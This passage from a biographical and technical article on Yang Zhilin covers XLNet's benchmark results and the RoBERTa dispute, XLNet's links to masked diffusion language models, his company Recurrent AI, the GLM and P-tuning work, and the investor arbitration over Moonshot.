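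In the preprint, XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks and set records on 18. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.75% on RACE, a set of nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer to the earlier SQuAD test, the share of questions answered exactly right rose from 78.98% to 86.12%.

Fine-tuning XLNet-Large was also expensive. According to the release notes, a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory could hold only one full-length sequence, so reproducing many of the results required 32 to 128 processors.

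For the ablations, the group trained smaller 12-layer models on BERT's data alone. Each score is the median of five runs. MNLI tests how well a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The ablations are the same in the preprint and the final paper.

| Version | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 64.3 | 76.30 | 84.34 |
| Transformer-XL with BERT's objective | 65.03 | 79.56 | 84.88 |
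| XLNet-Base | 66.66 | 80.98 | 85.63 |
| XLNet-Base without cached memory | 65.55 | 80.15 | 85.32 |
| XLNet-Base without runs of targets | 65.95 | 80.61 | 85.49 |

On SQuAD, a Transformer-XL trained with BERT's objective achieved about 70% of XLNet's advantage over BERT. The permutation objective mattered more on RACE. But XLNet was also trained to predict runs of neighbouring tokens, which BERT's objective does not include. Without that training, XLNet's lead over that Transformer-XL is about one point on RACE and SQuAD and 0.6 on MNLI. This is probably the best estimate of the new objective's own contribution at this model size.

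### The RoBERTa dispute

The large XLNet model had much more training than BERT as well as a new objective, so it was unclear which of the two was responsible for its headline gains. In July 2019, Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington argued in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". They kept BERT's architecture and hidden-token objective, but trained for longer on up to 160 GB of text, used larger batches and chose new tokens to hide each time a passage was used. They also dropped BERT's second task, predicting whether two passages belonged together. The resulting model beat the June version of XLNet on all eight tasks of the GLUE language benchmark for which both had development-set scores.

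Yang, Dai and colleagues responded in the final paper, which they presented at NeurIPS in December 2019. They retrained XLNet-Large with RoBERTa's settings, including a batch of 8,192 sequences, which took about 5.5 days on the same number of chips. RACE accuracy rose to 85.4%, compared with 83.2% for RoBERTa. The preprint had reported that continued training did not help on later tasks, so this improvement partly supports Liu and colleagues' view of how much the training recipe matters.

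Multiplying batch size by steps shows how many sequences each model processed. The table orders the large models by that number.

| Model | Sequences (billions) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 0.26 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet, BERT's data | 0.26 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's data | 0.8 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 0.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| XLNet, June 2019 | 1.0 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
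| RoBERTa, longer training | 2.4 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 4 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| XLNet, final paper | 4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |

When trained on about 2.4 times as many sequences as the June XLNet, RoBERTa scored higher on most tasks, but it overtook XLNet on SQuAD 2.0 only in its longest run. When both were trained on about 4 billion sequences, XLNet led by 1.2 points on SQuAD and 0.6 on MNLI, though RoBERTa stayed slightly ahead on two small GLUE tasks. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

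One of the NeurIPS reviewers helped prompt the comparison in the table's second row. The three reviews, published as NeurIPS's *XLNet* (2019), were favourable, but the third reviewer called the comparison with BERT slightly unfair. The original BERT sometimes hid only part of a word during training, leaving the rest as a clue. A newer version hid whole words, and the reviewer asked for a comparison with it using the same training text. Yang's group trained XLNet-Large on BERT's data and compared it with the best of three BERT-Large versions, including the whole-word one. XLNet scored higher on all 11 tests. RACE rose from 75.1 to 77.4 and exact match on SQuAD 2.0 from 82.8 to 85.1. Most of the other gains were between 0.4 and 1.5 points, but the gain on RTE, a small dataset, was 7.2.

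The same reviewer asked why a random order should work better than the order in which people speak and write. The group replied that a model trained on permutations learns to predict "New" from "York" as well as "York" from "New". This explains the advantage over left-to-right training, but not over BERT, which also learns in both directions. According to the NeurIPS summary, the reviewers were very satisfied with the response.

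The same-data comparison is good evidence that XLNet as a whole was better than BERT, but it may not have been perfectly even. Liu and colleagues report that BERT used shorter sequences for the first 90% of its training, whereas XLNet always used 512 tokens and so may have processed more text. Their own small models avoid this difference. Their best version of BERT, trained on BERT's data for the same number of full-length sequences as XLNet-Base, scored 65.6 on RACE, 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0 and 84.7 on MNLI. XLNet-Base scored about one point higher on each. On SQuAD, their model also matched the Transformer-XL trained with BERT's objective, which suggests that better training could account for much of the improvement attributed to Transformer-XL in the ablations.

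RoBERTa therefore showed that the ten-point gain on RACE in the June results did not measure the value of the new objective. The best BERT trained on the original data had already closed 3.1 points of that gap, and XLNet on the same data added 2.3. The rest came with more text and longer training. RoBERTa did not rule out an advantage for XLNet's method, and the matched comparisons consistently favour XLNet by a small margin.

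### Why left-to-right prediction won

XLNet's margin of about a point was not enough to make up for its more complicated method. RoBERTa kept BERT's network, which engineers already had, and improved only its training. The field's main interest then moved from fine-tuning to text generation. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a left-to-right model, performed many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. A left-to-right model can use all the relevant text when the prompt puts the passage and the question before the answer.

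Left-to-right training is also efficient because it makes a prediction at almost every token, while XLNet predicts one in six. Generation also takes little compute, because the model can reuse stored keys and values. XLNet could in principle write in any order, but its pretraining gave it little practice at predicting text from almost no context. Even GLM, a blank-filling method that Yang later worked on, writes the text in each blank from left to right.

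Learning every order can also slow training. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two networks with the same architecture on the same text, one left to right and one in random orders. The random-order network learned much more slowly at first.

### Diffusion models and the return of random orders

XLNet's objective has nonetheless come back, mostly under another name. A masked diffusion model learns to restore texts in which anything from none to all of the tokens are hidden. To write, it starts from a fully hidden text and fills it in over several steps. Xue and colleagues set out why its training objective is equivalent to prediction in random orders:

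$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log p(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_{<t}})=T\,\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left[\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{r=t}^{T}-\log p(x_{z_r}\mid x_{z_{<t}})\right]$$

The left side is XLNet's full objective with the sign reversed. On the right, the model has *t* − 1 visible tokens and predicts all the hidden ones. The two sides are equal because in a random order, the visible tokens are a random set and each hidden token is equally likely to come next. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) names XLNet as a forerunner of this research. XLNet differs mainly in that it trained only on the last sixth of each order and used two streams instead of the mask symbols that diffusion models use.

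In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was competitive with Meta's LLaMA3 8B. It also beat GPT-4o at recalling the preceding line of a poem, a task that suits a model trained in both directions. But *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents LLaDA's successor, acknowledges that the first LLaDA trailed Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and that left-to-right models still dominate. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reached 100 billion parameters by converting models already trained to predict from left to right.

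Diffusion has a clearer advantage when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) kept the architecture and data the same and varied only the order of prediction. Random orders turn each text into many different prediction tasks, so a model can keep learning from repeated passes over it.

Diffusion language models have the same weakness that Yang's group criticised in BERT. They are fast only if they fill in several tokens per step, but they then predict those tokens independently and can produce phrases like "New Angeles". Guo and Ermon (2025) used XLNet to address this problem in *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding*. Their method has XLNet guess several tokens at once, then compute their joint probability in a single pass, and it rejects guesses that don't fit together. They chose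 XLNet because they knew of no other architecture that could do both.

The method preserved the quality of the output but cut generation time by only about 9%. A second test showed a drawback of partial prediction. The original XLNet was good at filling in one missing sentence of a five-sentence story, with a word-overlap score of 14.4, but it scored only 7.7 when three sentences were missing. After Guo and Ermon fine-tuned it to predict larger shares of a text, it scored 18.0.

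*OrderGPT* (Chenhe Yang, Lyu and Hu, 2026) also bears on the NeurIPS reviewer's question about random order. In that study, a small model learned its own prediction order, starting from random orders and with no information about the natural order of the words. The learned order was almost exactly left to right. The model's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 39.2, against 55.6 for a model that kept training on random orders. Training on one arbitrary order throughout did no better than training on random orders. Moving gradually from random orders to an arbitrary one, as the researchers did with the learned order, lowered perplexity only to 51.8, so most of the benefit came from following the natural sequence. The researchers also proved that, for some kinds of data, a network of limited capacity must do worse on random orders than on the best one. Their proof uses the same limit on the softmax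 that Yang Zhilin and Dai identified in 2017.

Mixing the two approaches may work better than either alone. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model that begins with left-to-right training and gradually introduces random orders. On One Billion Word, the model reached a perplexity of 22.36, slightly better than the 22.83 of a left-to-right Transformer.

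## Recurrent AI and the return to China, 2016 to 2023

Yang co-founded Recurrent AI (循环智能) in 2016, early in his doctorate, so he already had a company in China while he worked on Transformer-XL and XLNet. It sold software that analysed sales conversations. Some English reports translate the Chinese name as "Circular Intelligence" or "Circulate Intelligence".

### Founders and their roles

AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report, names Yang and Zhang Yutao as co-founders of Recurrent. Zhang, a Tsinghua classmate of Yang's, is now Moonshot's chief technology officer. Caixin Global also names Chen Qicong, a Carnegie Mellon alumnus who was Recurrent's chief executive by early 2023, as a founder. Jeff Jie signed the company's slides as "Co-founder & COO", so the co-founder title may have included people who joined later.

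Registry data quoted in DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？* confirm the date, showing that a Beijing company in the Recurrent group was founded in 2016. Chen, Yang and Zhang Yutao each hold 27.19% of it. These stakes probably don't reflect how the founders divided the whole business, because they total almost 82%, which leaves little for the venture funds that paid for Recurrent's growth. Chinese start-ups often place foreign investors' shares in an offshore holding company, and Recurrent has one.

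For the years before 2019, the records support calling Yang a co-founder of Recurrent but don't show that he ran it. He was studying in Pittsburgh, and neither of his best-known papers lists Recurrent as an affiliation. He was more committed after his return, since he and Zhang Yutao later needed to be released from an obligation to work full time for Recurrent. Both men were still directors of the holding company in October 2026, although by then Recurrent was seeking compensation from them.

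### From a recorded call to sales advice

Slides that Recurrent AI prepared in about 2022 outline the product, and two shorter descriptions fill in the details: one from EqualOcean, a business news site, and GSR Ventures' *Recurrent AI Leading SalesTech Company*, from an early investor. A call went through roughly these steps:

1. The software collected the recording, along with conversations from other channels.
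2. Speech recognition turned the recording into text.
3. Semantic analysis found keywords and labelled parts of the conversation, which produced structured data that a computer could count and compare.
4. The system checked the call for quality, added to a profile of the customer and generated reports.
5. Managers could see what their best salespeople did differently, and a real-time assistant advised the sales staff.

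A customer might object that a rival's insurance is cheaper. Once the software has labelled thousands of such objections, a manager can compare the replies that led to sales with those that didn't, and the assistant can suggest a better reply during the next call.

Recurrent's slides give examples of what customers learned. At a property insurer, salespeople who promoted one product earned 1,812 yuan per customer, 47% more than the 1,230 yuan earned by those who offered a choice. At a credit company, the weakest fifth of the sales staff made comparisons with competitors 0.39 times as often as the strongest fifth. These are correlations from Recurrent's own marketing. Good salespeople may compare products more often because they know the market better, in which case telling weaker colleagues to do the same might achieve little.

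The best-documented buyer is China Merchants Bank, which used Recurrent's software in its call centre. According to the slides, more than 1,000 of the bank's salespeople used the assistant daily, and efficiency improved by over 20%. The slides don't define efficiency, and they list the centre's staff as "500+" before the project. EqualOcean mentions the education companies New Oriental and Zuoyebang and the classified-advertising company 58.com as examples of businesses with large stores of conversations, so they may not all have been customers. Recurrent claimed that its software helped more than a million salespeople every day.

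In September 2020, Recurrent raised $12 million in a round led by Sequoia China, with GSR and Wanwu Capital also investing. MergerLinks' *Boyu Investment and Sequoia led a $38m round in Recurrent AI* (2021) records the larger round that followed in December 2021. The two rounds total $50 million, about half of the nearly $100 million that Caixin Global reports overall.

### The Transformer-XL claim

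Recurrent is more than two years older than the Transformer-XL paper, so its original product can't have used the method. Profiles of Yang often state that the company's product ran on Transformer-XL, which could be true of a later version. Yang had helped invent the method, the code was public, and a model with a long memory suits long phone calls. But the profiles usually don't give a date or name a source at the company.

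In its own slides, however, Recurrent names Pangu, which it developed with Huawei, as its language model and doesn't mention Transformer-XL. Neither model could have been the whole product, which also needed speech recognition and industry-specific labels. The slides advertise more than 10,000 ready-made "semantic" models for that purpose. Transformer-XL was therefore at most one component for part of the company's history, and even that lacks first-hand confirmation.

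### Why Yang returned

Yang returned to China after finishing his doctorate in 2019. In July 2026, Yang's former adviser Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had worked at Apple himself, disclosed that the company had offered Yang a job, Combs reported. According to Caixin Global, Apple's attempts to recruit him included a position in its China operation, but he preferred to build a company because he thought large technology firms were too slow to turn research into products.

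Kimi K3's success in 2026 revived interest in Yang's decision to return to China. Some people blamed US immigration rules, but the known facts offer little support for that. Yang had co-founded a Chinese company three years before he graduated, and the job he turned down with Apple in China would not have required an American visa. Visa worries may still have made staying in the US less attractive, but his wish to run a company explains both his return and his refusal of the Apple job.

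### Pangu and Wu Dao

Back in China, Yang worked on large language models both at Recurrent and with his former teacher Tang Jie at Tsinghua. Profiles tend to credit him with leading or building two big projects from this period, Pangu and Wu Dao.

Huawei's cloud division announced the Pangu language model in April 2021. Caixin Global describes Recurrent as a partner in the work and notes that the developers billed Pangu as the first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. Recurrent's slides also list Huawei Cloud as a partner and advertise Pangu's first place on CLUE, a set of Chinese language tests. Recurrent's involvement is well supported, but Yang's own contribution is less clear. The technical paper that many readers associate with the Pangu name, also from April 2021, describes a separate model, PanGu-α, from Huawei and the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Yang is not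 among the paper's dozens of authors.

Wu Dao was a programme at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. Tang directed the programme, and more than one team contributed. Its best-known product, Wu Dao 2.0, had 1.75 trillion parameters when the academy presented it in June 2021, ten times as many as GPT-3. It was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so the number of parameters can grow much faster than the computation. Yang co-authored FastMoE, software for training such networks across many processors, and two language-model methods connected with the programme, GLM and P-tuning. Caixin Global reported that he "participated" in Wu Dao, which is a safer description than saying he led it.

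### GLM and P-tuning

GLM, which Du Zhengxiao, Qian Yujie and colleagues released in March 2021, trains a model to fill in blanks. It replaces each randomly chosen stretch of text, whatever its length, with a single blank. The model can use the remaining text on both sides of a blank, but writes the missing words from left to right. For "New York is a city", it might receive "[blank] is a city" and have to produce "New", then "York", then a signal that the blank is complete. Like XLNet, it can therefore use "New" when predicting "York".

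GLM also fills the blanks in random order, similar to XLNet's random prediction orders. But XLNet needs the exact position of each missing token, and therefore the number of missing tokens. GLM gives each token two position numbers, one for the location of the blank in the text and one for the token's place within the blank. This lets the model write an answer of any length. It also doesn't need XLNet's second stream of hidden states, because the next target is always the following word in the current blank. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GLM scored about five points higher on average than BERT models of similar size trained on the same data.

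P-tuning, from the same month, concerns how to prompt a trained model. Liu Xiao, Zheng Yanan and colleagues showed how sensitive such models are to wording. They asked a BERT model to name the country a place is in. With the prompt "[place] is located in which country? [answer]", it was right 31.4% of the time. Inserting "In" before the answer raised accuracy to 51.1%.

P-tuning replaces part of the prompt with vectors that need not correspond to any word. Training adjusts these vectors, as it would a network's parameters, to make the right answers more probable. With this method, the best GPT-style model answered 64% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, over 20 points above the previous record. The paper's other main result, which its title *GPT Understands, Too* refers to, was that left-to-right models with learned prompts could compete with BERT on understanding tasks,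 where researchers had thought them weaker.

Yang was also the last author of papers by smaller groups, a position that in computer science usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work. TLM, from November 2021, avoided general pretraining. For each task, it selected a small amount of text resembling the task's examples from a large collection, then trained a new model on that text and the examples together. On eight classification tests, it matched or beat RoBERTa-Large with about a hundredth of the computation. ZeroPrompt, from January 2022, trained models on 1,000 tasks, many times more than earlier work had used, and tested them on new tasks without giving them examples. Its data came from real business use as well as academic collections, which makes it the clearest link between his research and Recurrent's commercial work.

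| Work | Yang's place among the authors |
|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Not an author |
| FastMoE | Fourth of six |
| GLM | Sixth of seven, before Tang |
| P-tuning | Sixth of seven, before Tang |
| TLM | Last of four |
| ZeroPrompt | Last of seven |

Yang's position near the end of GLM's author list suggests a senior role, and the published version names him and Tang as the two corresponding authors. However, members of Tang's group were first authors on GLM and P-tuning, and GLM became the basis of the models that Tang's company Zhipu sells. The paper on GLM-130B, the much larger model that followed in 2022, doesn't list Yang as an author.

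### Leaving Recurrent

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Yang decided around the end of that year to start a company devoted to general-purpose language models. Moonshot began in early 2023, with Zhang Yutao as a co-founder. Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares.

In a public statement in December 2024, Yang wrote that he and Chen had agreed in February 2023 to set up Moonshot as an independent company and give Recurrent a stake for free. He said that every Recurrent director, including those appointed by outside investors, then signed a resolution approving the arrangement, and that a contract between the companies released him and Zhang Yutao from their full-time duties. Beijing Business Today quoted the statement at length in an article reposted by Sina.

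According to 新立场NewPosition's *Kimi估值500亿美元，杨植麟的旧账追到了上市门口* (2026), he also said he had made personal concessions by giving up half his Recurrent shares for nothing and helping the company sell some of its Moonshot shares when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank left it short of cash.

### The investors' case

In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors began arbitration against Yang and Zhang Yutao at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre. TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) identifies them as GSR Ventures, Jingya, Boyu, Huashan and Wanwu (which it spells "Wanyu"). Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also lists Recurrent as an applicant. The investors alleged that the two men had started Moonshot and raised money for it before getting the investors' written consent. David Morrison,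 a lawyer for Yang and Zhang Yutao, replied that the case had no legal or factual basis and promised to contest it, according to TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024).

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Zhu Xiaohu, GSR's managing partner, said that Recurrent's directors signed the resolution only in January 2024, long after Moonshot had begun work. Yang's statement that every director signed is compatible with this. The signatures would show that the board consented, but not that it did so before he raised money or that each investor had separately waived its rights.

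Zhu's main complaint concerned Zhang Yutong (not Zhang Yutao), a former GSR partner who had backed Recurrent in 2016 and is now Moonshot's president. Zhu said Zhang Yutong received nine million Moonshot shares when the company began, about 14% of the original total and more than Recurrent's stake. He accused her of hiding this from GSR and from Recurrent's shareholders, including when she signed the board resolution. According to a later letter from Recurrent's lawyers, she resigned from the board in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's claim that she signed the resolution.

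Yang answered that he had invited her to be a co-founder because he lacked experience in business strategy and fundraising. An unnamed person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that she had to earn her shares over four years, while Recurrent's were available immediately. These replies give a reason for her shares but don't address whether she should have disclosed them.

Zhu also maintained that Moonshot had started as a project inside Recurrent and had been in development there for over two years (Sun, 2024, *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*). Recurrent's work on Pangu and ZeroPrompt shows that it was developing large language models well before 2023, but not that Moonshot's Kimi models descend from that work. Yang dates the decision to found Moonshot to the end of 2022.

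### From arbitration to settlement talks

Zhu said in December 2024 that he wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and did not care about the shares. Compensation nevertheless became an obstacle. Yang offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted. By February 2025 both sides had paid their fees and the centre had formed a tribunal, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025).

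The accusations grew more serious in March 2026, when Recurrent's lawyers wrote to Moonshot's investors. The letter, which Reuters saw, alleges that someone moved servers with important language-model data from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary in April 2023 without permission, and that other data was deleted in September 2024 on Zhang Yutao's instructions. The letter contains no evidence for either allegation, and Reuters could not verify its claims. Recurrent and its investors were also considering a separate case against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

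In July 2026 The Telegraph reported that the parties had settled through the Hong Kong centre. That report was wrong or premature, because on 12 October Reuters reported that the case was still in arbitration and that Moonshot's executives were holding settlement talks before the company's planned Hong Kong share listing. The only sources for the talks are unnamed people, who did not know whether an agreement was close.

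An unnamed source told Reuters that Recurrent and its investors wanted compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares, on top of the 9.5% that Recurrent had received. The source estimated that this compensation was worth more than $700 million, based on Moonshot's $30 billion valuation in June. That is far less than 10.5% of $30 billion, presumably because Moonshot has issued many new shares since 2023. At the valuation of about $50 billion that Bloomberg's sources gave in October, the claim would be worth over $1 billion.
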